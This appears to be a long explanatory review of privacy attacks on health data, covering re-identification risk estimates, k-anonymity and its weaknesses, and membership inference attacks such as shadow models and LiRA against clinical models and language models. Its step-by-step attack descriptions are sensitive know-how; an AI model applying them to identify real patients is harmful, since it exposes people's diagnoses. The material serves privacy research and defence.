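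Statistical agencies have long estimated K. *Record level measures of disclosure risk for survey microdata* explains how μ-Argus, a program from the Dutch national statistical agency, uses the released sample to calculate the expected value of 1/K for each record. *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* tests a more direct method, which is to generate an artificial population from the sample, draw a new sample from it, carry out the matching and count how often the matches are correct.

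*Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) estimates the risk for each person separately. In its hypothetical example, a Californian health insurer publishes the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 customers, without names. An employer finds exactly one record that fits an employee with breast cancer, and the insurer replies that the record could belong to any of the other 99,000 customers. The paper estimates how likely it is that the record is the employee's.

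Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen person has the target's combination of values, and n the size of the population. The chance that nobody else in the population shares the combination is

uniqueness = (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance that a match is correct is higher, because an attacker still has an even chance if one other person shares the combination, and one in three if two do. Adding up these cases gives

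correctness = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / (np)

The hospital cannot find p by counting, because most detailed combinations appear once or never in a sample. Rocher and colleagues instead estimated how common each value is on its own and how strongly each pair of columns is related. They combined the two with a Gaussian copula, a standard formula for joining separate distributions into one. For ten columns, describing the relations takes only 45 numbers.

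"Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models" (2019) tests a method for estimating how likely a person is to be unique in a population, given a set of their attributes. The tests used 210 populations made from census and survey data, the largest with almost nine million people. From a 1 per cent sample, the method's estimate of the share of unique people was wrong by 4.1 percentage points on average. Of the people it rated more than 95 per cent likely to be unique, fewer than 7 per cent were not. An organisation that releases only a sample of its data therefore often has weak grounds for claiming that an apparent match could be someone else.

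Governor Weld had an estimated 58 per cent chance of being unique on birth date, sex and ZIP code, close to Barth-Jones's 62 per cent. The match had a 77 per cent chance of being correct. If the insurance data had also shown that he had five children, the chance would have been 99.8 per cent.

The best-known result from the study is that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98 per cent of people in Massachusetts unique, though an attacker would have to know all 15 correctly. The method assumes that the release is a random sample of the population, which hospital patients are not. For hospital records, the researchers suggest fitting the model to census data before applying it to the records.

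Researchers usually test an attack on a few hundred or a few thousand people, and its success rate falls as the number of candidates grows. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) give a law that predicts how fast it falls, using only success rates at several smaller sizes and no access to the data. The law summarises these rates in two numbers: entropy, which measures how much information the attacker's facts carry on average, and tail complexity, which measures how far the population is spread over rare combinations of such facts. If an attack identifies 99 per cent of 100 people and 80 per cent of 1,000, the law predicts about 21 per cent for 10,000.

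The researchers tested the method on 476 curves of re-identification success. When they forecast to a population ten times larger than the one tested, the typical error was 5 percentage points for matching on fixed attributes such as demographics, 4 for matching on a few points from a long record such as a shopping history, and 10 for machine-learning methods such as face recognition. The method was more accurate than the usual curve-fitting methods in almost every comparison.

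They also forecast that, worldwide, a face-recognition program would pick the right person from a single photograph 62 per cent of the time among 7.5 billion people, and that a few technical details of a web browser would identify a device 75 per cent of the time among four billion. These figures are much less reliable. The face program had been tested on a million faces, so the forecast covers a population more than 7,000 times larger. In the researchers' own tests, forecasts for populations a thousand times larger than the sample were typically wrong by 23 to 33 percentage points, depending on the type of attack.

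A forecast also applies only to the technique tested. The 2025 study predicted that identifying authors by their writing would succeed only in small groups, based on software tested on 500 authors. A year later, the language models in Lermen's test succeeded among far more candidates because they used the content of people's writing as well as its style. A low forecast is therefore weak evidence that data is safe. Rocher and colleagues add that a forecast does not measure any individual's risk, since some people are still easy to identify when the average is 5 per cent.

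### Thresholds

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which publishes reports of clinical trials, recommends a maximum acceptable risk of 0.09, and Health Canada uses the same figure, according to *Advancing data science in drug development through an innovative computational framework*. This is about one in eleven, so in effect everyone should be in a class of at least about eleven people.

Other organisations state the minimum class size directly. El Emam and Dankar found that data holders often treated three as the minimum, that five was the usual recommendation, and that few went above 15. The US Department of Education also describes three as the minimum, and mentions five and ten as safer choices. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines reports that health researchers usually choose between five and 15 when they share data with a small group, and calls the choice arbitrary. The numbers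 come from statisticians' customs about how few people a cell in a published table may describe. There seems to be no evidence that a class of 11 is safe and a class of eight is not.

Whether a release passes a threshold also depends on which attacker the organisation has in mind. In the twelve-row table, the highest risk from a journalist is 0.05, so the release passes at 0.09 without any changes. Against a prosecutor it fails badly, and the hospital could pass only by merging all twelve patients into one class. The result depends just as much on which columns the hospital treats as quasi-identifiers. *Advancing data science* separates quasi-identifiers that anyone can find in public registers, such as a birth date, from those that only acquaintances know, such as medical history and the dates of important events. If the hospital includes what Ruth's colleagues know, most of its classes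 shrink to one patient.

### Testing by attack and by expert opinion

An organisation can avoid some of these assumptions by asking someone to attack the data. The ICO recommends imagining a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who starts with no special knowledge of the people in the data but wants to identify one of them. The intruder can use the internet, libraries and public records, and can ask around, but does not hack computers or commit burglary. In a motivated-intruder test, someone takes this role for a limited time and the organisation checks the names they find.

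Branson, Good and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report*, describe such a test under the EMA's and Health Canada's rules. The attackers used the anonymised report of a trial of an anti-inflammatory eye drop to try to name the trial's 500 American patients, and found six suspected matches.

The study reports only suspected matches, but Branson and colleagues list earlier tests that give some idea of how many such matches are correct. In the US health department's test, two of 20 suspected matches were correct. When British researchers attacked a national labour survey using information from the web, six of 50 suspected matches were correct. With commercial data, 14 of 50 were correct. If between 10 and 28 per cent of the six suspected matches in the eye-drop trial were correct, the attackers identified one or two patients at most.

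This evidence is reassuring but limited. The researchers included staff from the drug company Novartis and from Privacy Analytics, a firm that sells anonymisation services. The test also shows only what one team could do in 2020. Nobody knows how well Lermen's web-searching model would do on the same report.

When there is neither a formula nor a realistic attack, organisations can ask experts. Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues did this for brain scans in November 2026 (*An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*). Twenty-two researchers first listed the kinds of data they knew and scored how likely each was to identify a person, from 1 to 5. They agreed that raw head scans deserved a 5, because software can rebuild a face from them and compare it with photographs. For maps of brain activity during a task, the median score was 1, but the scores varied widely. Some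 researchers had judged whether anyone could name the person, and others whether the pattern was unique to that person.

The organisers therefore asked the experts to rate 34 types of data separately for re-identification and singling out, and small groups then met to settle the doubtful cases. They classed one type, raw MRI and CT scans, as identifiable. They classed 20 as distinctive, meaning the data can be used to single people out but poses no obvious risk of re-identification, and 13 as low likelihood.

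Maps of the connections between brain regions are the clearest example of a distinctive type of data. The experts gave them 4 out of 5 for singling out, because they can show that a person in one study is the same person as in another, but only 2 for re-identification, because no public collection of brain maps has names attached. Pernet and colleagues complain that many papers use "identification" in their titles when they have shown only that brains are unique, and that data protection officers may take the word literally.

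Researchers who tried to identify people from scans with the face removed succeeded 9.6 per cent of the time with 157 candidates, 0.8 per cent with 6,500 and 0.03 per cent with 865,000.

The consensus is useful for ranking types of data, but an expert's rating of 2 out of 5 is not a probability and cannot be compared with 0.09. The first author recruited the experts through personal contacts and asked them to invite others. Brain-imaging researchers also have an interest in being able to share brain scans. The experts considered only scans of people without visible abnormalities. They left out the ages, diagnoses and other facts that usually accompany a scan, although these often make a person easier to identify than the scan itself does.

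### When a whole class has the same diagnosis

All these methods measure the chance of finding a person's row, but an attacker may not need to find it. If all five men in their seventies in the twelve-row table have heart failure, a prosecutor who knows that a man is one of the five learns his diagnosis, despite having only a 20 per cent chance of picking his row. Statisticians call this a homogeneity attack.

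Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed l-diversity as a remedy in 2007. In its simplest version, every class must contain at least l different values of the sensitive attribute, such as the diagnosis. This stops an attacker from being certain of someone's diagnosis, but not from making a good guess. A class with four cases of heart failure and one of asthma meets the rule for l = 2, yet an attacker who guesses heart failure will be right four times in five. A stricter rule from the same year, t-closeness, requires the distribution of diagnoses in each class to be close to the distribution in the whole table.

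The stricter rule, t-closeness, makes the table less useful for research. If every class has nearly the same mix of diagnoses, the table can no longer show that heart failure is more common at 75 than at 35, and medical researchers usually want to study such differences. Both l-diversity and t-closeness also depend on the hospital correctly separating the columns an attacker might know from those the attacker wants to learn.

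### Guessing what the attacker knows

Critics of k-anonymity regard this division as guesswork. Defenders of the method reply that specialists are good at judging what outside information is available, and that the well-known attacks succeeded against data that no specialist had properly prepared. Cohen (2022) tested this reply in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, using data that specialists had carefully prepared.

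Harvard and MIT had published records of 476,532 students who took free online courses on their platform, edX. Professors of computer science and statistics supervised the work, and lawyers checked it against the US law on student privacy. The table was meant to be 5-anonymous for 17 sets of quasi-identifiers. One set was the list of courses a student had enrolled in. Each of the other 16 combined a student's gender, year of birth and country with enrolment in one course and the number of forum posts they wrote for that course.

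Cohen found that 33,925 students, or 7.1 per cent, were unique on all these facts combined. Many students had not given their gender or birth year, so a record that looks unique may fit several people. After leaving out these doubtful cases, Cohen still found 9,125 unique students. Even the list of courses alone was unique for 245 students, probably because the team had deleted some rows at a late stage and so broken up groups of matching records that had been large enough.

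An employer would not know how often an applicant had posted in a forum, but people list their completed courses on LinkedIn. Cohen found 333 students whose completed courses and basic details made them unique and who had also failed at least one course. He searched LinkedIn for 135 students with unusual combinations, using a $119.95 subscription, and matched three. Each had dropped or failed a course that their profile did not mention. Cohen could not contact them to check the matches, but put his confidence at 90 to 95 per cent.

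Cohen re-identified three of the 135 students he searched for, and his attack needed no skill beyond typing course numbers into a search box. El Emam's side of the debate could fairly say that the risk was low, because the data covered nearly half a million students. The data holders' main mistake was to check each set of columns separately, without accounting for someone combining them. Harvard and MIT replaced the data with a heavily redacted version after Cohen told them about the attack.

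Defenders can also treat every column as a quasi-identifier instead of guessing which ones are. No sensitive columns then remain, so l-diversity and t-closeness reduce to k-anonymity, and a homogeneous class reveals nothing the attacker didn't already know. But wide tables lose a lot of detail. If the hospital's table has fifty columns, hardly any two patients match on all of them, and making five match means making nearly every value less precise.

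### Undoing the blurring

Cohen showed that even this strict version can fail, because a program that blurs as little as possible reveals information through which values it blurs. For example, two patients might both be recorded as old, with their values for "rich" hidden to make the table 2-anonymous. If both were rich, or neither was, their rows would already have matched and the program would not have hidden those values. So one of them must be rich and the other not. The reader can work this out without any outside knowledge, but can't tell which patient is rich.

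With many columns, such clues add up. Cohen uses the term "downcoding" for reversing part of the blurring, and proved that for some kinds of data an attacker can do this to a fixed share of the records, with near certainty and without knowing anything about the individuals. For more contrived data, the attacker can do it to every value in the table with a probability arbitrarily close to 100 per cent.

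The proof assumes that the anonymising program generalises along a fixed hierarchy, such as city to country to continent, and never blurs more than it needs to. It also assumes that the table has enough columns for its number of rows and that the attacker knows how the data is distributed in the population. Cohen constructed the distributions for the proof, had not yet tried the attack on real software, and knew of no package that guarantees minimal blurring. The result shows that the protection depends on a property of the data that nobody checks before release, but it does not show that any published table is exposed. *Why the k in k-anonymity does not reflect any re-identification probability* likewise concludes that 1/k is not a limit on the risk if the release lets someone rebuild the original table.

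### A formal definition of singling out

In 2014 the EU's data protection authorities named three dangers that anonymised data must avoid. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as singling out a person's record, linking two records about the same person, and inferring one attribute from others. The authorities gave no mathematical test for any of the three, but Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim supplied one for singling out in 2020.

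In one test of disclosure risk, the attacker sees the release and writes a description, such as "a woman born on 3 March 1988 who has had two kidney operations". The attacker succeeds if exactly one record in the original data fits. An attacker can often do this without seeing the release, so success alone does not show a privacy failure.

Suppose there are n people in the data, and w is the probability that a random person fits the description. Any one of the n people can be the one who fits, while the other n − 1 do not, so the chance that exactly one person fits is

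n · w · (1 − w)ⁿ⁻¹

If a description fits each person independently with probability w, its chance of fitting exactly one of n people is largest when w = 1/n. That chance is then (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, or about 37 per cent for large n. In a company of 365 people, for example, "born on 10 May" has a 37 per cent chance of fitting exactly one person, if births fall evenly over the year. An attack that isolates a record 37 per cent of the time may therefore do no better than one made without the released data.

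Cohen and Nissim count only descriptions that would hardly ever isolate someone by luck. If a description fits one person in a million and the data covers 1,000 people, the chance of isolating someone by luck is 0.1 per cent. An attacker who succeeds much more often than that must have learned something from the release. Kulynych and colleagues apply the same idea by subtracting the baseline success rate without the release from the success rate with it.

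K-anonymity fails this test. Suppose a 5-anonymous table has a class of exactly five patients, and almost nobody else in the population shares their full set of blurred values. The attacker combines those values with an arbitrary condition that about one person in five meets, based on a detail the blurring has hidden, such as an exact birthday within a certain range. The chance that exactly one of the five patients meets the condition is 5 × 1/5 × (4/5)⁴, or 41 per cent. The baseline is close to zero, because almost nobody in the population fits the combined description.

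In this attack, the attacker can write one such description for each class but cannot tell which ones isolate a single person. On the data it applies to, Cohen's downcoding removes this weakness by producing a long list of descriptions that, with near certainty, each isolate a different person.

How much this matters for real people is disputed, partly over terminology. The EDPB's 2026 draft uses "record isolation" for finding a row that is unique in the data, and reserves "singling out" for cases where someone can also tie that row to a particular person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Kulynych and colleagues treat singling out in Cohen and Nissim's sense as necessary but not sufficient for re-identification. Cohen and Nissim's test is stricter than record isolation because it requires a description that fits almost nobody in the population, and such a description probably points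 to one real person. But an attacker with that description still has to find out who the person is. A description based on an arbitrary range of birthdays, for example, helps only an attacker who has a list of names and birthdays.

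## How membership inference against a predictive model works

An attacker can sometimes infer whether Ruth was in the hospital's data from published averages alone, without a row to match to her. Geneticists discovered this in 2008, and computer scientists later applied the idea to trained models.

### Finding one person's DNA in an average

In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) set out to help forensic investigators determine whether a suspect's DNA is in a mixture left by many people on one surface. They used SNPs, positions in the genome where people commonly differ by one letter. Each SNP has two variants, A and B, and everyone carries two copies, so the share of A in one person's DNA is 0, 0.5 or 1. In a mixture of many people's DNA, the share can be any value between 0 and 1.

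The test compares the person with two averages, one from the mixture and one from a reference population of similar ancestry. For SNP number j, let Yⱼ be the share of A in the person's DNA, Mⱼ the share in the mixture and Popⱼ the share in the reference population. Then

Dⱼ = |Yⱼ − Popⱼ| − |Yⱼ − Mⱼ|

This is positive when the person is closer to the mixture than to the population. Suppose the share of A is 0.30 in the population and 0.31 in the mixture. A person with two A copies gets 0.70 − 0.69 = 0.01, and a person with none gets 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01. One such value means almost nothing, because any mixture differs a little from the population by chance. But someone whose DNA is in the mixture has pulled every average slightly towards their own values, so their D is slightly positive on average. To detect this, the test combines all s SNPs:

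T = mean(D) / (SD(D) / √s)

T is close to zero for an outsider and, with enough SNPs, large for a member. If a member's D averages 0.0005 with a standard deviation of 0.015, T is 0.7 with 500 SNPs, which could easily be chance, and 7.5 with 50,000 SNPs, which is too large to attribute to chance.

Homer and colleagues ran the test on mixtures of DNA from known people. In every mixture of more than 40 people, it identified all the members and no one else, even when each person had supplied only about 0.2 per cent of the DNA. In mixtures of two people, it also flagged the members' parents, who share much of the members' DNA.

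These results also mattered outside forensics, because studies of the genetics of disease often published the average for each SNP among their patients. They did so partly because researchers believed that averages hide individuals. Anyone who had a person's genetic data could now test whether that person was among the patients, and so learn the diagnosis.

The test needs careful calibration. If the reference population has different ancestry from the mixture, an outsider can look like a member. *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies* reports simulations with groups of 100 to 10,000 people, in which the share of outsiders the test flagged differed from the intended 5 per cent. A test based on linear regression did much better. Attacks on trained models have the same difficulty, because the attacker has to know what the result would look like for someone who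 was not in the data.

### Comparing a prediction with the truth

An attacker can use a model's predictions to infer whether someone's record was in its training data. Suppose Ruth's colleague has her full hospital record and knows that she was readmitted within thirty days. The colleague enters her details, and the model returns a probability of readmission. If that probability is unusually close to 1, her record was probably in the training data.

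This attack requires much more knowledge than a linkage attack, which might need only three facts about Ruth. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) notes that membership inference would be far more concerning if it worked with substantially less information about the person.

The simplest attack uses the model's loss, a measure of how wrong a prediction was. For a model that predicts probabilities, the usual loss is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the true outcome. If the model gave Ruth's readmission a probability of 90 per cent, the loss is 0.11, and at 31 per cent it is 1.17. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so the attacker guesses that any record with a loss below some threshold was in the training data.

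Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, proved how this kind of attack depends on overfitting. They measured an attacker's advantage as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. If the attacker flags as a member every record whose outcome the model predicts correctly, the advantage equals the model's accuracy on training records minus its accuracy on new ones. The overfitted readmission model was right for 94 per cent of training patients and 71 per cent of others, so this attack has an advantage of 23 points. But if the attacker tests equal numbers of members and non-members, only about 57 per cent of the people flagged will be members.

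### Shadow models

To set a better rule, an attacker needs to see how a model of this kind behaves on records it has trained on and records it hasn't. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, solved this by training imitations of the model, called shadow models, on data the attacker controls. The attack has five steps:

1. Collect records similar to those behind the hospital's model.
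2. Train several shadow models on different samples of these records, if possible with the same software the hospital used.
3. Ask each shadow model about its own training records and about an equal number of other records, and label its predictions "in" or "out".
4. Train another program, the attack model, to tell the two kinds of prediction apart. Shokri and colleagues trained one for each outcome the original model could predict.
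5. Ask the hospital's model about the target, and give its prediction to the attack model.

An attacker who has no records similar to the training data can invent some. One method starts with random values and repeatedly changes a few of them, keeping each change that raises the model's confidence in a chosen outcome. This method relies on the assumption that records the model classifies with high confidence resemble its training data. Against a model of shopping habits built with a Google service, the attack was 90 per cent accurate using only invented records.

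In their medical test, Shokri and colleagues used records of 67,330 hospital stays in Texas. They had Google's service train a model on 10,000 of the stays to predict which of the 100 most common procedures a patient had undergone, from details such as diagnosis, age and length of stay. They also built ten shadow models. Half the records in the test were members, so random guessing would have been right half the time. For half of the procedures, more than 70 per cent of the records that the attack flagged as members were members, and for over 20 procedures more than 85 per cent were.

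The model had overfitted. It was 66 per cent accurate on its training records and 51 per cent on others. Later researchers have also criticised the dataset as too simple to be a good test of privacy, though many real hospital models use similar tables.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Neither attack accounts for some patients being easier to predict than others. Any reasonable model will correctly predict that a healthy young man who had his appendix out won't be readmitted within thirty days, so his loss is low whether or not his record was in the training data. Ruth's case is harder to predict, so a moderate loss for her might be strong evidence of membership. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes how early attacks used one threshold for everybody, and how much better attacks perform with a separate threshold for each record.

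Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, put this into practice with the likelihood-ratio attack, often called LiRA. For Ruth it works as follows:

1. The attacker trains a large number of shadow models, typically 256, and includes Ruth's record in the training data of half of them.
2. Each shadow model gives a probability p for Ruth's true outcome, which is that she was readmitted. The attacker converts it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)), because values on this scale roughly follow a bell curve.
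3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the values from the models that had her record, and another to the rest.
4. The attacker asks the hospital's model about Ruth, converts the answer to the same scale, and calculates

Λ = (height of the "in" curve at that value) / (height of the "out" curve at that value)

5. If Λ is above a cut-off, the attacker concludes that Ruth was a member.

Suppose the shadow models trained without Ruth's record gave her a readmission probability of about 31 per cent, and those trained with it gave about 70 per cent. On the φ scale these are −0.80 and 0.85. Suppose also that both curves have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the hospital's model gives 65 per cent, or 0.62 on the φ scale, Λ is about 50, so that prediction is about fifty times as likely if her record was in the training data as if it was not. For the man with appendicitis, the two curves would almost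 coincide, and Λ would be close to 1 whatever the model predicted.

An attacker can use the same 256 shadow models for every target by putting each record in the training data of a random half of them. Carlini and colleagues also describe a version that takes less computation and uses only shadow models trained without the target. It checks whether the real model's answer is unusually close to the truth compared with the answers of those models. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, this version found at most a fifth fewer members than the full attack when both used the same number of shadow models.

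The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that, at a fixed false-positive rate, no test has a higher true-positive rate than a likelihood-ratio test computed from the entire model. LiRA uses only the model's output on one record, so a better attack could still exist.

### Why researchers report very low false-positive rates

Researchers used to summarise an attack by its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of members it flags and the share of non-members it does not flag. An attack that flags 1 per cent of members and no non-members has a balanced accuracy of (1 + 100) / 2 = 50.5 per cent, barely better than tossing a coin. But everyone it flags is a member, so if the training data came from an HIV clinic, the attack reveals the diagnosis of one patient in a hundred.

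An attack can also beat chance on average without reliably identifying members. Carlini and colleagues ran the loss-threshold attack on a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs. Its balanced accuracy was about 60 per cent, but of the 1 per cent of photographs with the lowest loss, which the attack rates as most likely to be members, only 48 per cent were members. The attack succeeded mainly by recognising non-members, since a photograph the model got badly wrong had almost certainly not been in the training data.

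Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1 or 0.001 per cent. Their CIFAR-10 results show how much this changes the comparison:

| Attack | Balanced accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold (Yeom and colleagues) | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models (Shokri and colleagues) | 59.6% | 0.3% |
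| Likelihood ratio (Carlini and colleagues) | 63.8% | 8.4% |

Many papers also report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the attack separates members from non-members perfectly. The AUC has the same weakness as balanced accuracy because it averages the true-positive rate over all false-positive rates, including those too high to be useful to an attacker.

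These scores are now several years old, but newer attacks have mostly reduced the computation that membership inference needs without making it stronger. RMIA, published in 2024, can work with only one or two shadow models. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) reports that RMIA and another attack, Attack R, find more members than LiRA when the attacker can train only a few shadow models. With more than 128, LiRA finds substantially more, including nearly all the members the others find.

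### What makes a model leak

Overfitting is the best-known cause, but the usual measure of it, the gap between training and test accuracy, can be misleading. When Jebreel and Sánchez rebuilt Carlini's CIFAR-10 model, it was 99.9 per cent accurate on its training photographs and 93.6 per cent on new ones, a gap of only about six points. But its average loss was 71 times as high on new photographs, because its predictions were far more confident on the training ones. LiRA found 10.3 per cent of members at a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate.

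Jebreel and Sánchez then trained the model while altering the photographs at random and switching off some of the network's units at each step. The loss ratio fell from 71 to 1.9, and LiRA found 2.7 per cent of members. When they started from a model already trained on a large public image collection, LiRA found 0.5 per cent. Accuracy on new photographs rose at each stage, to 97 per cent. The hospital may therefore be able to reduce this risk and improve the model at the same time.

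They suggest the loss ratio as a quick check that doesn't require running an attack, but it is only a rough guide. Their model of shopping records had a ratio of 1.7, lower than that of the carefully trained photograph model, but LiRA still found 4.5 per cent of its members.

A model can also leak without overfitting. Yeom and colleagues showed this by sabotaging the training software so that, for each real record, it secretly added an artificial one calculated with a key that only the attacker had. The model learned the artificial records too, and still performed almost as well on new cases as a normal model, but an attacker with the key could query it on those records to learn who was in the training data. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes Yeom's work as showing that the gap between a model's performance on training data and on new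 data can limit an attacker's advantage, which is true of some attacks but not of this one.

Membership inference usually works better when the training set is small, because each record has more influence on the model. In Shokri's tests on CIFAR-10, the share of flagged photographs that were members fell from 78 to 71 per cent as the training set grew from 2,500 to 15,000. This matters for clinical models, which are often trained on small groups of patients. Attacks on synthetic data show a similar effect. In *Membership Inference over Diffusion-models-based Synthetic Tabular Data*, Cheng and Bahmani (2025) identified far more members when they cut the number of training rows.

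Risk also varies greatly between records in the same dataset. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and compared each photograph's loss in the models that had trained on it with its loss in those that hadn't. The difference was tiny for some photographs, but for others it was so large that a single answer from the model would reveal whether the photograph was in the training data. Unusual photographs tended to be the most exposed. In the hospital's data, the equivalent is a patient like Ruth, whose rare heart disease makes her record unlike any other.

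Jebreel and Sánchez report that attacks using a model's parameters are only slightly better than attacks using its predictions, because the loss on a record is the strongest single sign of membership. The exceptions are models whose files contain training records, such as nearest-neighbour models.

### Results on clinical models

Since 2025, several studies have tested models that use medical records. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) tests two models of a recent type, which the developer trains in advance. The hospital supplies its patients' records as examples when it wants a prediction, and membership here means being among those examples. On a public dataset about risks in pregnancy, the likelihood-ratio attack was close to 100 per cent accurate for the most exposed records, even by a cautious estimate. We can infer little from this about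 the typical patient, but average accuracy across all patients would have hidden the risk to these women.

*TabPATE* (2026) tests the same type of model against four kinds of attacker. The weakest can only read the model's predictions, and the strongest can also add false examples to the real ones. All four could infer membership to some extent, and the more capable attackers did better. A hospital can therefore reveal who its patients are even if it never trains a model on them.

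*Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) summarises work by Knolle and colleagues, which found that including a patient's record in the training data can substantially shift the model's prediction for that record, and that for some patients this makes membership inference almost perfect. The paper adds that the shift also affects the same patient's later records, including some from after their health had changed. The researchers' main worry is misdiagnosis, since the shift may cause the model to miss a new illness. But the finding also suggests that an attacker without the exact record the hospital used might succeed with a more recent one, perhaps from another hospital.

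Attackers can also infer whether a whole group's data was used for training. *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026) describes an attack that uses shadow models to work out which of several public patient datasets a clinical model was trained on. An attacker who knows that someone took part in one of those studies could then infer that that person's data was used.

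The evidence on clinical language models is weaker. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) reports limited but measurable leakage from Llemr, a model that answers questions about patients' records. The researchers tested only this model and did not train shadow models, so a stronger attack might have found more.

### Large language models

Training a large language model is so expensive that most researchers have used weak attacks that need no shadow models, and these often do no better than guessing. It was therefore unclear whether language models leak little information about membership or the attacks were too weak to detect it. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and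 one billion parameters, on up to 50 million web texts each. They ran LiRA with 128 shadow models per attack.

The membership inference attack worked, but not very well. Its AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 on models trained in the usual way, with each text shown once. Larger models were not consistently more vulnerable. The AUC was highest for a model with 85 million parameters and lowest for the one with 489 million.

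Training on the same data repeatedly increased the risk. After ten passes, the attack's AUC against a model with 140 million parameters had risen from 0.573 to 0.797. At that model size, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million training texts and was below 0.7 with far fewer or far more, so smaller training sets did not always make models easier to attack. Long texts and texts used late in training were easier to detect.

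On average, the chance that LiRA would correctly identify a given text as a member varied by about 14 percentage points between training runs. For many texts that chance was close to 50 per cent, so their classification could easily change from one run to the next. Of the 1,000 texts LiRA rated most likely to be members, 713 were. Hayes and colleagues then checked whether anyone could make the model reproduce those texts. For the easiest one, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90 per cent chance of success. Membership inference and text extraction thus seem to measure different things.

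The largest model in the study was very small by current standards, so these results may not hold for the models behind today's chatbots. Organisations more often fine-tune an existing model, training it further on their own documents. These documents are usually few and the model may go through them several times, both of which can raise the risk. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best attack in one set of tests had an AUC of 0.72 and found about 5 per cent of members at a 1 per cent false-positive rate.

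### Disputes over the tests

Some of the highest scores for attacks on language models come from flawed tests. Outsiders rarely know which texts a commercial model was trained on, so researchers have often treated texts from before its training cut-off as members and later texts as non-members. Several studies reported AUCs of about 0.8 this way. But newer texts also differ from older ones in things like the events they mention, so an attack may be detecting a text's date rather than its membership. In 2024, Debeshee Das and colleagues showed that guesses made without using the model could beat the published attacks.

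Hayes and colleagues avoided the problem by randomly splitting one collection of texts into training and non-training sets, and their attack still did better than chance. The flaw had therefore exaggerated a real risk. A hospital can test its own model the same way by leaving a random sample of patients out of the training data. Comparing this year's patients with last year's would repeat the mistake.

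Another complaint is that most tests contain equal numbers of members and non-members, which an attacker would seldom find in practice. As with linkage attacks, precision falls when few of the people tested are in the data. In Shokri's shopping test with the Google service, a typical attack found nearly all members, and 94 per cent of the records it flagged were members, which implies a false-positive rate of about 6 per cent. If only one person in a hundred had been a member, about 14 per cent of the flagged records would have been members. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) made an early case for judging attacks by precision.

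Carlini and colleagues prefer true-positive and false-positive rates because these don't depend on the base rate, so readers can apply the base rate that fits their case. Their attack on CIFAR-10 found 2.2 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.001 per cent, which gives a precision of about 96 per cent even with a base rate of 1 per cent. The base rate depends on what the attacker already knows. For a stranger it might be one in a thousand, but Ruth's colleague knows that she was in that hospital that year, and if the hospital trained the model on half of that year's patients, the base rate is 50 per cent.

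Jebreel and Sánchez object that a real attacker can't reliably achieve such a low false-positive rate. Carlini and colleagues chose the cut-off using the model's answers about records whose membership they already knew, whereas a real attacker has to estimate it from shadow models. When Jebreel and Sánchez did this for the carefully trained CIFAR-10 model, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001 per cent, the actual rate averaged 0.033 per cent. Precision was 91 per cent when 10 per cent of the records tested were members, and 67 per cent when 1 per cent were. Repeated attacks with fresh training runs also flagged largely different records at very low false-positive rates.

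This objection seems right about typical records but is less convincing for the most exposed ones, since the results are averages over all records and three of the four datasets are collections of photographs. Jebreel and Sánchez themselves accept that a precision of 67 per cent does not remove the risk. An insurer or employer might treat someone differently without proof.

Critics also object that few attackers would train 256 shadow models to learn one fact about one person, and that hardly anyone could afford to do so for a large language model. Hayes and colleagues reply that such an attack is still useful because it shows roughly how much attacks that need less computation could achieve. The objection is weak for hospitals anyway, because a readmission model based on a few thousand patients can be trained in seconds. Even Carlini's photograph models took only about six minutes each to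 train, so 256 of them would take about 26 hours on one machine.

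## What synthetic data can still disclose

A synthetic table contains no real patients, but the model that generated it learned from real patients and can leak information about them, as a predictive model can. But the attacker has less information to use. Ruth's colleague can compare the hospital readmission model's prediction for her with what really happened. A synthetic table makes no predictions, so the colleague has to look for traces of Ruth in rows about invented people.

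### How a generator invents patients

Researchers call the program that learns from the real table and then produces artificial rows a generator. El Emam, Mosquera and Bass (2020), in *Evaluating Identity Disclosure Risk in Fully Synthetic Health Data*, used a method that is common in health research, which builds the columns one at a time. For a table of ages, diagnoses and readmissions it works roughly like this:

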